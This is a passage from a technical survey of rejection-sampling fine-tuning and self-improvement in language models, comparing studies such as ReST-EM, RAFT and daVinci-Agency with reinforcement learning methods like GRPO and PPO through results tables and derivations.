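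In the PaLM 2 experiments of Singh and colleagues, whose method is called ReST-EM, gains did not shrink with model size on these harder problems. Compared with the pretrained models, accuracy on the MATH test rose by 5.9 points for a smaller model and 6.3 for the largest. On introductory programming problems from the APPS collection, it rose by 5.6 and 6.4 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more, but this is less safe because the differences are under one point and the experiments were too expensive to repeat. In another of their tests, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000, which they suspect was chance variation between runs.

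The improvement also remained when both models used extra compute at test time. With a majority vote over 64 answers per MATH problem, the pretrained model scored 44.0% and the trained one 48.8%.

Singh and colleagues found that models trained on their own solutions clearly outperformed models trained on human-written ones. That comparison favoured the models' own solutions, because there were up to ten of them per problem and only one human solution. The researchers therefore ran a matched test on the roughly 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once. They trained one copy on a single human solution per problem and another on a single correct model solution per problem, chosen at random. The copy trained on model solutions still did better. This is good evidence that filtered outputs can replace human-written solutions where a verifier exists. The test doesn't account for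 the compute needed for sampling, and the method still depends on people for the problems and the answer key.

More rounds did not always help. On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round. In the second, accuracy kept rising on the training problems but fell on the test problems. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS supplied only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH. Training on either set caused no major loss on 23 unrelated reasoning tasks, and the model trained on MATH improved somewhat on them when it could reason step by step.

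### Learned reward models

There is less public evidence for tasks without a verifier. Lambert describes rejection sampling as among the most widely used and least documented methods for training models on human preferences. He says it has no standard implementation and no accepted explanation for why it works so well. His examples of its use include the Llama 2 chat models, Anthropic's early helpful and harmless assistant, and WebGPT, OpenAI's system for answering questions with information from the web.

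WebGPT applied best-of-n to finished answers, so its results measure the benefit of selecting answers, not of training on them. The Llama 2 chat models were trained in several stages, and Lambert cites the Llama 2 report and those on early versions of Claude as showing that repeated stages improve the final model. However, a stage can also add new preference data collected on the latest version of the model, so an improvement from one stage to the next cannot be credited to the filter alone.

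Average reward rose in Dong and colleagues' RAFT runs, but this evidence has a different weakness, because RAFT used the same reward to select the training answers. The rise confirms that the training worked as intended, but people might see a smaller improvement in the answers.

The same problem affects an otherwise informative study of machine translation, *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started from models trained on human translations. In each round, the current model translated the training sentences many times, and Metric X, a reward model for translation quality, scored the results. The researchers then fine-tuned the model several times on the same batch, raising the score threshold each time (for example, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1), so each pass used fewer but better translations.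 Reusing the batch saves computing time because sampling takes a lot of it. Human translations that passed the threshold stayed in the training set to keep the model from drifting too far.

On a German-to-English test, the average reward on a 100-point scale rose from 70.9 for the starting model to 77.8 after one round and 83.1 after two. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached 71.6 with about as much training data as one round used. The second round added 5.3 points on this test but only 0.8 on an internal set of English-to-Chinese web translations.

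Gulcehre and colleagues also applied best-of-n to the trained models. The best of them needed fewer than ten samples to match the reward that the starting model reached with 200. A service that samples 200 translations per request could therefore cut its sampling by at least 95%. With 200 samples, a model from the later passes reached the highest possible reward and outscored the human reference translations. Its translations may be excellent, but it may equally be that Metric X stops distinguishing good translations from merely high-scoring ones near the top of its scale.

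The size of these gains is uncertain because Metric X both filtered the training data and scored the trained models' translations. There is stronger evidence that the models did improve, because human raters also judged their translations to be better than the starting model's.

### Rejection sampling in current training pipelines

The early studies mostly applied the method right after pretraining or supervised training. Lambert notes that developers can also use it after reinforcement learning, including reinforcement learning with a verifier. They then train a fresh model on the filtered answers to pass on the gains from the earlier stage.

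*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, Tencent's technical report of July 2026, describes such a stage in unusual detail and credits the approach to work that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published in 2025. Tencent first trained a model with reinforcement learning until it reasoned well about physical tasks. The report describes further reinforcement learning as an expensive way to extend that reasoning to more questions. The team instead took a large pool of questions that had answers but no reasoning, and had the trained model write four chains of reasoning for each.

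The team then applied three filters. The final answer had to reach a threshold under the reward function from the reinforcement learning stage, with a separate threshold for each type of task. A language model rejected reasoning that was incoherent, repetitive or unconnected to the image. Finally, the team favoured questions on which the surviving chains agreed, to guard against lucky guesses. About a million examples remained. The last filter adds to the skew towards easy prompts that any correctness filter produces, because the questions on which four attempts agree tend to be those the model already answers reliably.

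Tencent trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples, together with the remaining questions and their bare answers, and then ran a final stage of reinforcement learning. One pass through the cycle was enough, according to the report. The finished model averaged 65.6 across 38 tests, compared with 57.2 for a model from the previous generation and 61.2 for the strongest rival of similar size. Tencent also changed the supervised data, the language model and the image encoder between the two generations, so the 8.4-point improvement reflects the whole pipeline. The million filtered examples could account for most of it or very little.

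### Experiments that isolate the filter

A cleaner experiment holds everything constant except the selection. The software that accompanies Lambert's book does this by pairing each run on the highest-reward answers with a run on randomly chosen ones. Lambert says that if the selected answers do no better than the random ones, either the reward model or the sampled answers are providing no useful signal.

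Three of the published studies include a control close to this one. The second row of the table comes from *daVinci-Agency* (2026), which studies agents that carry out long programming tasks.

| Study and measure | Who wrote the answers | Before this training | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulcehre and colleagues, reward for translations (0–100) | The model itself | 70.9 | 71.9 | 77.8 |
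| *daVinci-Agency*, average of five tests (0–1) | The model itself | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| Slinko and colleagues, share of software problems solved | A stronger teacher | 7.0% | 28.5% | 30.9% |

Filtered data beat unfiltered data in all three studies, but a larger advantage from filtering did not mean that the model improved more overall. Filtering made by far the largest difference in *daVinci-Agency*, where the trained model ended up barely better than it began. It made the smallest difference for Slinko and colleagues, whose model more than quadrupled its score.

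The translation result is the easiest to interpret. A model trained on its own unfiltered answers is copying the distribution it already has, so ideally it should not change. Gulcehre and colleagues measured a gain of one point without the filter and 6.9 points with it, using the same 16 million samples. The 5.9-point difference is due to the filter, though some of it may come from additional training, because the filtered model went through four successive rounds of fine-tuning on those samples.

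### A filter that mostly prevented damage

*daVinci-Agency* reports a much larger contrast. Its tasks come from the history of nine public software projects. Each task is a chain of up to five related pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and the agent has to build each change on top of its own earlier work. The agent used GLM-4.6, a large open model. The researchers also used GLM-4.6 to score each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the change that human programmers had made. If the score was below 0.8, the agent received written comments and could revise its work up to three times. The researchers discarded runs that still scored below 0.8.

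The researchers then trained GLM-4.6 on the results. To measure the filter's effect, they made one training set with it and one without, both from 1,181 task descriptions. The average score was 0.421 with filtering and 0.205 without. The paper presents this as proof that the filter is the decisive factor in successful self-training.

However, GLM-4.6 scored 0.405 before any of this training, so the filtered data raised its score by only 0.016, and this gain was measured on a single test.

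| Test | GLM-4.6 before training | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (using many tools) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |

Without SciCode, the average score falls slightly, from 0.491 before training to 0.485 after training on the filtered data. The SciCode scores are consistent with a 65-problem test, in which case the model solved seven more problems after training. The ablation does, however, clearly show that the filter prevented severe damage.

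The unfiltered version lost more than four fifths of its SWE-bench score by training on its own output, which is puzzling because such training should in theory have changed little. The paper's explanation is that failed runs are noise and that the model unlearned its existing abilities. But the model was already producing such failures on these tasks. Habits that had appeared only on very long, very hard tasks may have spread to ordinary ones. The filtered version also benefited from the reviewer's comments, and the reviewer had seen the human solution. The two versions therefore differed in more than selection, since one used raw attempts and the other used attempts that the agent could correct with indirect help from human work.

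The paper's best result came from training on only 239 runs, which raised GLM-4.6's average across six tests from 0.441 to 0.475, with most of the gain on Toolathlon and SciCode. When the researchers built 2,786 examples from isolated pull requests instead of chains, the average was 0.315, well below the untrained model. If those examples passed the same 0.8 threshold, as the description of the method suggests, passing a filter doesn't guarantee that an example is worth training on.

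### Filtering and masking a teacher's mistakes

The software experiment by Slinko and colleagues is the most carefully measured of the three, but it concerns distillation. The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the training data came from SWE-smith, a public collection of about 25,000 attempts by a stronger model at programming tasks. The final code failed its tests in 61% of these attempts. The researchers took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts and evaluated each trained student seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

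The untrained student solved 7.0% of the problems. Training on all 10,000 of the teacher's attempts raised this to 28.5%, and training on only the successful ones raised it to 30.9%. Discarding the failures added 2.4 points, about a tenth of the total gain. The difference in size between the two training sets hardly affects this conclusion, because training on 5,000 failed attempts alone also gave about 28.5%. Most of the student's gain came from learning how the teacher worked, whether or not the teacher succeeded.

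The benefit of such data also depends on the student. *daVinci-Agency* trained GLM-4.6 on 66,000 SWE-smith attempts, and the model's SWE-bench score fell from 0.608 to 0.404. The attempts were far above Qwen2.5-Coder's level but apparently below GLM-4.6's. Large gains from a teacher's filtered answers are therefore weak evidence about how much a model can gain from its own.

Slinko and colleagues' own method keeps the failed attempts but removes their harmful steps from the loss, so the student is not trained to reproduce them. A critic, Claude Sonnet 4, read each attempt and labelled every step as good, unnecessary or harmful. The student still saw the harmful steps as part of the history, so it could learn how the teacher recovered from them. The critic labelled only 7% of the steps in failed attempts as harmful. A filter that discards whole attempts is therefore wasteful on long tasks,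 because most of the steps it discards are sound.

Masking these steps raised the score to 32.2%, 3.7 points above training on everything and 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3) above discarding the failures. The interval calls for some caution because two students trained the same way from different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. Slinko and colleagues therefore trained five more students on failed attempts alone, two with masking and three without. Masking again added about one point (interval 0.4 to 1.8).

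The masked version also trained on twice as many attempts as the version with successes only, and the critic cost $660. Both versions solved 45.8% of the problems at least once in seven tries, so masking made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not increase the number it could solve.

On 444 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand, the critic identified only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. These errors probably explain why the score dropped from 32.2% to 29.4% when Slinko and colleagues also masked steps in the successful attempts. An apparent detour in an attempt that passed its tests may have been necessary.

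## Why can a model learn anything from its own answers?

A model's outputs come entirely from the model, so it may seem that training on them cannot teach it anything. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data-processing inequality. Let M be the facts of a task, such as the correct answers to a set of problems, W the model's parameters, and Y any text the model generates. The mutual information I(M; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about M. If Y depends on M only through W, then

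I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; W)

Sampling more answers, sorting them or retraining on them cannot get round this limit.

An external reward, from a verifier or a reward model trained on human preferences, can add information because the selected answers then depend on M through the scores as well as through W. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical of self-improvement by language models alone, makes the same distinction between further computation, which improves access to what fixed data already imply, and independent verification, which can supply new input. Each pass-or-fail mark adds little, carrying at most one bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. On a prompt that the model solves 20% of the time, a mark can carry 0.72 bits on average, and at 2% only 0.14.

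Without an external reward the inequality does apply, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. The rules already determine the best moves, so by the standard measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The paper proposes another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and computation can increase it. A language model may similarly be able to learn from its own answers if it is better at recognizing good answers than at writing them. Selecting the good answers and training on them then makes good answers more likely on the first attempt, without requiring new facts.

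### The generation-verification gap

Whether a model can improve this way depends on how well its own scores track the quality of its answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity for this. If f is the model that writes the answers, g the model that judges them, and J the average true quality, then

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after selection by g) − J(f's answers)

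For self-improvement, f and g are the same model. With right-or-wrong answers and a threshold filter, the gap is the accuracy of the answers kept minus the accuracy of all the answers. Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and as a judge accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability s. Then

accuracy of the answers kept = pt / (pt + (1 − p)s)

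Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. About 52% of the accepted answers are then correct. Even a quite poor judge can help, as long as it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, filtering shrinks the training set without making it more accurate.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per prompt from pretrained Qwen, Llama and Yi models and had each model judge each of its answers once. In one format, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned about the answer before grading it from 1 to 10. They then calculated the gap between the accuracy of the answers the model scored well and the accuracy of all its answers. Finding this gap requires no training, so it is a cleaner measure than the improvement after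 fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned two mid-sized Qwen models on GSM8K, accuracy after the first round rose by more than the gap because the models also learned to put the answer in the required format.

On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less under nearly all judging formats, even though they solved some of the problems. Among larger models, the gap showed no clear trend with size, because a strong model has fewer errors left to remove. With the reasoned grades, the relative gap, which is the gap divided by the room for improvement, rose steadily and roughly in line with the logarithm of pretraining compute. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

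The task matters as much as model size. The table shows accuracy and gap, both in percentage points, for Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

No model could improve itself on trivia. Song and colleagues reason that a model which didn't learn a fact in training lacks the knowledge both to answer the question and to judge an answer to it. On Sudoku, only the largest models improved. The puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check, but the smaller models could not check solutions reliably. A few lines of code can do that check, so an external verifier would help the smaller models on Sudoku.

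The gap also shrinks as the loop repeats. When Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size.

### Sharpening and the coverage requirement

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, mathematically analyze self-improvement without outside reward. They call it sharpening, which means concentrating a model's probability on the answers that score highest under its own self-reward. Their self-reward is the log-probability that the base model gives the whole answer. This is easy to compute for a given answer, but finding the most likely answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method can always avoid a search that grows very rapidly with length. Generating one token at a time can miss the most likely answer, even if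 the model always takes the most probable next token (greedy decoding).

Suppose a model reaches the right result 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many wrong results, none above 10%. If the trainer draws many samples, keeps those with the most common result and fine-tunes on them, accuracy can approach 100% without outside help. If a wrong result is the most common, the same procedure drives accuracy towards zero. A later section covers the collapse that can follow when the reward is a model's agreement with itself.

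The algorithm that Huang and colleagues analyse is fine-tuning on best-of-n answers, with self-reward as the score. Its cost depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x)

where y* is the base model's most likely answer to x. For one prompt, 1/p is the average number of draws until y* first appears. The aim is a model that gives y* at least 1 − δ of the probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The total number of sampled answers that suffices is

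m = O( C × log(|Π| / ρ) × log(1/δ) / (δ ε²) )

Here |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce, ρ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and O means "up to a constant factor". The formula multiplies the number of draws per prompt by the number of prompts. Each prompt needs about (C/ε) × log(1/δ) draws for y* to turn up on nearly all prompts, and the fine-tuning needs about log(|Π|/ρ) / (δε) prompts to generalise. Doubling C doubles the total number of draws, and halving the tolerated share of failures quadruples it.

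Huang and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method that draws a fixed number of answers per prompt and observes their probabilities can do much better. Varying the number of draws with the prompt reduces ε² to ε. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the best-of-n distribution, and it applies to the most likely answer, which may not be correct.

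Rare answers dominate the average of 1/p, and with a verifier the same is true when p is the chance of a correct answer. In the earlier example, the three groups of prompts have success rates of 90%, 20% and 2%. The average of 1/p is 19, and the hardest group contributes nearly nine tenths of it. If that group's success rate were one in a million, the average would be about 333,000.

In experiments, likelihood was a useful but uneven guide to correctness. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from several models and kept the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling on every combination of model and task they tried, but beat greedy decoding only on some. It did worst with weak models and where it favoured short answers, which are more probable but leave out the reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on its most likely answers raised accuracy by a relative 19% on MATH and 2% on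 GSM8K, compared with the original model's greedy answers. These figures are probably optimistic, since the team picked promising combinations and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

### When the base model almost never succeeds

In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report an example of poor coverage. They trained small Llama models to use a search tool to answer questions that require facts from several documents. The 3-billion-parameter model got 4.0% right before training. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. In 93% of these groups of answers, every answer was wrong, so there was no difference in reward to learn from. A filter that keeps only correct answers would also have kept nothing from those groups.

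Training reduced the model's accuracy to 2.1% and its average number of valid searches per question from 1.6 to 0.8, although the questions usually need more than one search. It also reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 6.6% to 5.6%.

Drawing more samples could help, but it takes a lot of computation when correct answers are this rare. Xu and colleagues instead built candidates with a search that splices together parts of different attempts and breaks each question into sub-goals, so that it can recognise a partly successful attempt. After the same GRPO training on the answers this search found, the two models reached 9.1% and 10.7%. Each training step took nearly five times as long as with plain sampling. A more conventional tree search took longer still and reached only 4.3% with the smaller model, so extra computing time alone doesn't explain the gain. The process that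 generates the candidates therefore has to meet the coverage requirement, but it need not be plain sampling from the base model. *STaR* works around the requirement differently, by using hints that reveal the correct answer.

### Fine-tuning on good answers or selecting at answer time

A developer with a reward signal can fine-tune the model on good answers. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model unchanged, train a reward model, and use it to pick the best of several answers to each user's question (best-of-n). *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods in a simplified setting where each answer is a string of T bits and a target rule determines the correct string. In fine-tuning, the model learns from n good answers to predict each next bit. In best-of-n, the reward model learns from n of the base model's answers, each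 marked right or wrong. The table gives the results when only the last bit counts, as when a verifier checks only the final number.

| Situation | Fine-tuning | Reward model with best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| The model can represent the rule, and each prompt has one training answer | Error grows at most with log T | Error can grow in proportion to T |
| The model cannot represent the rule exactly | Can score zero, even if a perfect-scoring model was available | Can still score well if the reward model makes few errors |
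| The model can represent the rule, but the training answers vary | Examples needed can grow in proportion to T | Error does not depend on T, for a finite set of possible models |

Fine-tuning is clearly better in the first situation. For an answer of T = 1,000 bits, log T is about 7. Fine-tuning can fail in the second situation because the model is trained to predict each bit after a correct beginning, but in use it continues from its own earlier bits, so one mistake can make the rest wrong. The loss also gives every bit equal weight, even though only the last one matters.

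Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is probably closer to the third situation than the first, because answers that pass a filter usually vary, as the GSM8K solutions did. This may help explain why best-of-n at answer time beat the models trained to imitate it in Amini and colleagues' experiments. But several of these results are worst cases that Somerstep and colleagues constructed for the proofs, and real fine-tuning data can also include wrong answers that passed the filter.

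Best-of-n also depends on coverage. If the model has at least probability α of answering each prompt correctly, the analysis sets the number of samples per question at −log n / log(1 − α), where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, that is 41 samples when α is 20% and 456 when it is 2%. Somerstep and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when the model is expressive enough to learn the task exactly, and best-of-n when it isn't.

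### When the judge improves with the writer

In all the methods so far, the judge is either fixed or soon stops being useful. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* by training one model both to answer prompts and to grade the answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers, which they had checked against human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale.

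The researchers then departed from rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Adding only the good answers to the training set did not help, so their success with DPO is not evidence that filtering alone would work with this kind of judge.

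The model improved at both answering and grading. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model after the first DPO round beat its predecessor on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and the second round brought a similar gain. The model ranked pairs of answers the same way people had 78.7% of the time before the first round, 80.4% after it, and 81.7% after the second, although the new training data contained no grading examples. The researchers suggest that grading improved because it is a form of following instructions.

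Self-training improved grading much less than the human data did. A model trained without the grading examples ordered 65.1% of pairs correctly. Those examples added 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training added another 3.0. The answers also more than doubled in length, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced the win rates. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved, and the researchers conclude that the method mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has. They ran only two rounds of DPO, with one model, and expect the effect to level off.

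### New ability or better odds

Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether training adds ability or only makes answers the model could already give more likely. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If training only makes those answers more likely, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays level or falls. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with a verifier, but it is relevant to filtering because both methods train the model on its own answers.

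*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found the pattern that would be expected if training raises the odds of correct answers the model can already produce. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell, and with enough samples the base model overtook the trained one. By contrast, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that distillation from a stronger teacher raised pass@k. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern as the 2025 paper when they tested rejection-sampling fine-tuning on GSM8K, with gains at small k and losses at large k.

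Two other studies support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong under greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 samples. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used no training. It sampled from a version of the base model's distribution that favours answers with high overall probability, much like the sharpened distribution of Huang and colleagues. This nearly matched reinforcement learning on tasks similar to those used in the reinforcement learning.

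However, some results are hard to explain as a model becoming more likely to give answers it could already produce. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts each, but solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that such gains can come from getting individual steps right more often. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, it solves the problem 17% of the time. The researchers trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight afterward.

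In this example, whether the model could already solve a problem also depends on the number of samples. With a 0.24% success rate, it has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000, so by that standard it could already solve the problem. For someone who draws only one answer, though, a 70-fold increase in the success rate is as useful as a new ability.

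A filter can only select from what the base model writes. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so practice on problems it can solve may improve steps that harder problems also need. It may then produce correct answers to some of those harder problems in the next round. The gains can come with losses, however. Wang and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models lost some single-step skills they had already mastered.

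Controlled studies have tried to establish when training extends the range of problems a model can solve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This would explain why standard mathematics tests, which resemble much of the pretraining data, show so little gain. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills when the model had first learned the component skills separately. When supervised training had already covered the combined task, the model without reinforcement learning caught up within about 32 samples. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered pass@32 on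 GSM8K, while the same training applied directly to the pretrained model raised it.

Evidence from small numbers of attempts needs more caution. *KARL* (2026), on agents that search for information, reports that training solved prompts on which the original model had failed 16 times out of 16, and presents this as direct evidence of new capability. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all 16 attempts on almost one prompt in five. The prompts also came from the training set. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) notes that tests limit the length of an answer, so a model can score higher just by finishing within the limit. It therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. This test is lenient, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Even so, the study concludes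 that training mostly improved finishing and reliability, and rarely let a model solve problems it had been unable to solve before.

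## How does it compare with reinforcement learning that also uses rejected answers?

A correctness filter discards every wrong answer, which on hard prompts means nearly all of the model's answers. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO and PPO also train on wrong answers, making them less probable. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because filtered fine-tuning and the simplest form of reinforcement learning take the same training step when the answers are sampled from the current model.

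### One step on fresh answers

Let m(y | x) be the model in training, and let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's success rate s on a prompt is the sum of r × m(y | x) over all possible answers. To raise s, training follows its gradient, the direction in which it increases fastest. Since ∇m = m × ∇log m,

∇s = average of r × ∇log m(y | x) over answers y drawn from m

This is the policy gradient, which the REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 follows. Wrong answers have r = 0, so they contribute nothing, and correct answers contribute ∇log m, exactly as they do in supervised fine-tuning. The two methods' gradients are equal only while the answers come from the current model, so strictly the equality holds for a single step.

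The number of correct answers kept per prompt determines what this step improves. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that averaging over the correct answers to each prompt raises approximately log s instead of s. Keeping one correct answer at random has the same effect on average. With M samples per prompt, averaging multiplies the prompt's gradient ∇s by (1 − (1 − s)^M) / s, which approaches 1/s as M grows.

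| Rule | Weight at 90% success | At 20% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all correct answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep one per prompt, from 4 samples | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Keep one per prompt, from unlimited samples | 1.1 | 5 | 50 |

Keeping one answer per prompt therefore shifts effort towards hard prompts, and sampling more answers strengthens the shift. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that log s is the better objective, and reports up to 20 times GRPO's efficiency when the trained model can make many attempts at a problem. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one objective, because a flexible enough model has the same optimum under all of them, which is to answer every prompt correctly.

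Wrong answers lose probability even though the formula ignores them, because probabilities sum to one. Reinforcement learning usually makes this explicit by subtracting a baseline from every reward. If the baseline is s, a correct answer gets weight 1 − s and a wrong one −s. The average step stays the same, because ∇log m averages to zero over the model's own answers. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, split the gradient into these two parts, which combine to

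∇s = s(1 − s) × (average ∇log m over correct answers − average over wrong ones)

With fresh samples, penalising wrong answers makes each update less noisy but doesn't change its average direction. Any larger benefit must come from having few samples, reusing old ones, or weighting prompts differently.

### What goes wrong when answers are reused

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning normally draws answers once from the base model p and trains on them for many steps. To estimate the new model's success rate from old answers, each must count in proportion to how much more likely it has become, m/p. Filtered fine-tuning leaves out this ratio. What it maximises instead follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, with u = m/p. If a is the base model's acceptance rate on the prompt,

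s ≥ a × (1 + average of log(m/p) over accepted answers)

Training can change only one part of the bound, the average log-probability of the accepted answers, which is the fine-tuning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes this bound and notes that it loosens as the model moves away from the one that wrote the data. The bound is exact at the start, when m = p. If a is 20% and training copies the accepted distribution perfectly, the true success rate is 100%, but the bound guarantees only 52%. If a is 2%, it guarantees only 10%.

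A loose bound does no harm if the model can put all its probability on correct answers, but it matters when rewards are noisy or the model cannot fit every example. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) proposes a correction, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), which multiplies each accepted answer's loss by q/p, where q is an auxiliary distribution. The inequality then applies to m/q instead of m/p, so the bound stays tight if q stays close to the current model.

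Qin and Springenberg illustrate the correction with a choice between two levers. The data contain equal numbers of left and right pulls, and the right lever is better. Fine-tuning on the successful pulls gives a policy that pulls right about two thirds of the time, which is the result if right succeeds twice as often as left. With importance weights, the policy pulls right every time. Drawing fresh samples from the updated policy each round would approach the same result more slowly. If each round doubles the odds in favour of right, the share of right pulls rises from 67% to 80% to 89%.

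The gains on language models are less clear. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, but that is 20 correct answers on a test of only 30 problems. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested iw-SFT on rejection-sampled mathematics data. iw-SFT averaged 31.9 over five tests, compared with 30.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. In other comparisons with Llama models, it sometimes scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs a second model in memory to compute the weights, and it still does not train on rejected answers.

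### Filtering against GRPO, PPO and DPO

GRPO draws a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one the weight

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of 1.7 and each wrong answer a weight of −0.6. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt has no effect. Davis and Recht show that, with many samples, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies ∇s, the gradient of the success rate, by 1/√(s(1 − s)). This factor is 3.3, 2.5 and 7.1 for prompts with success rates of 90%, 20% and 2%, so GRPO also favours hard prompts, though less than maximising log s does.

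GRPO uses a safeguard from PPO called clipping, which compares each token's current probability with its probability when the answer was sampled. Once a token in a good answer has become, say, 1.2 times as likely, the loss stops increasing its probability. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. GRPO replaces the critic's predictions with the group's average reward.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared these algorithms with RAFT, Dong and colleagues' method, which in this study kept only correct answers. They also tested RAFT++, which adds the importance ratio and clipping but still trains only on the highest-reward answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct on prompts from Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems with known answers. In each iteration, the current model generated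 four answers to each of 1,024 prompts. The researchers tuned every algorithm and tested the models on Math500, Minerva Math and Olympiad Bench, averaging over 16 sampled answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy across the three tests, in percent.

| Method | Trains on rejected answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
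| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes, in pairs | 48.8 | not reported |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
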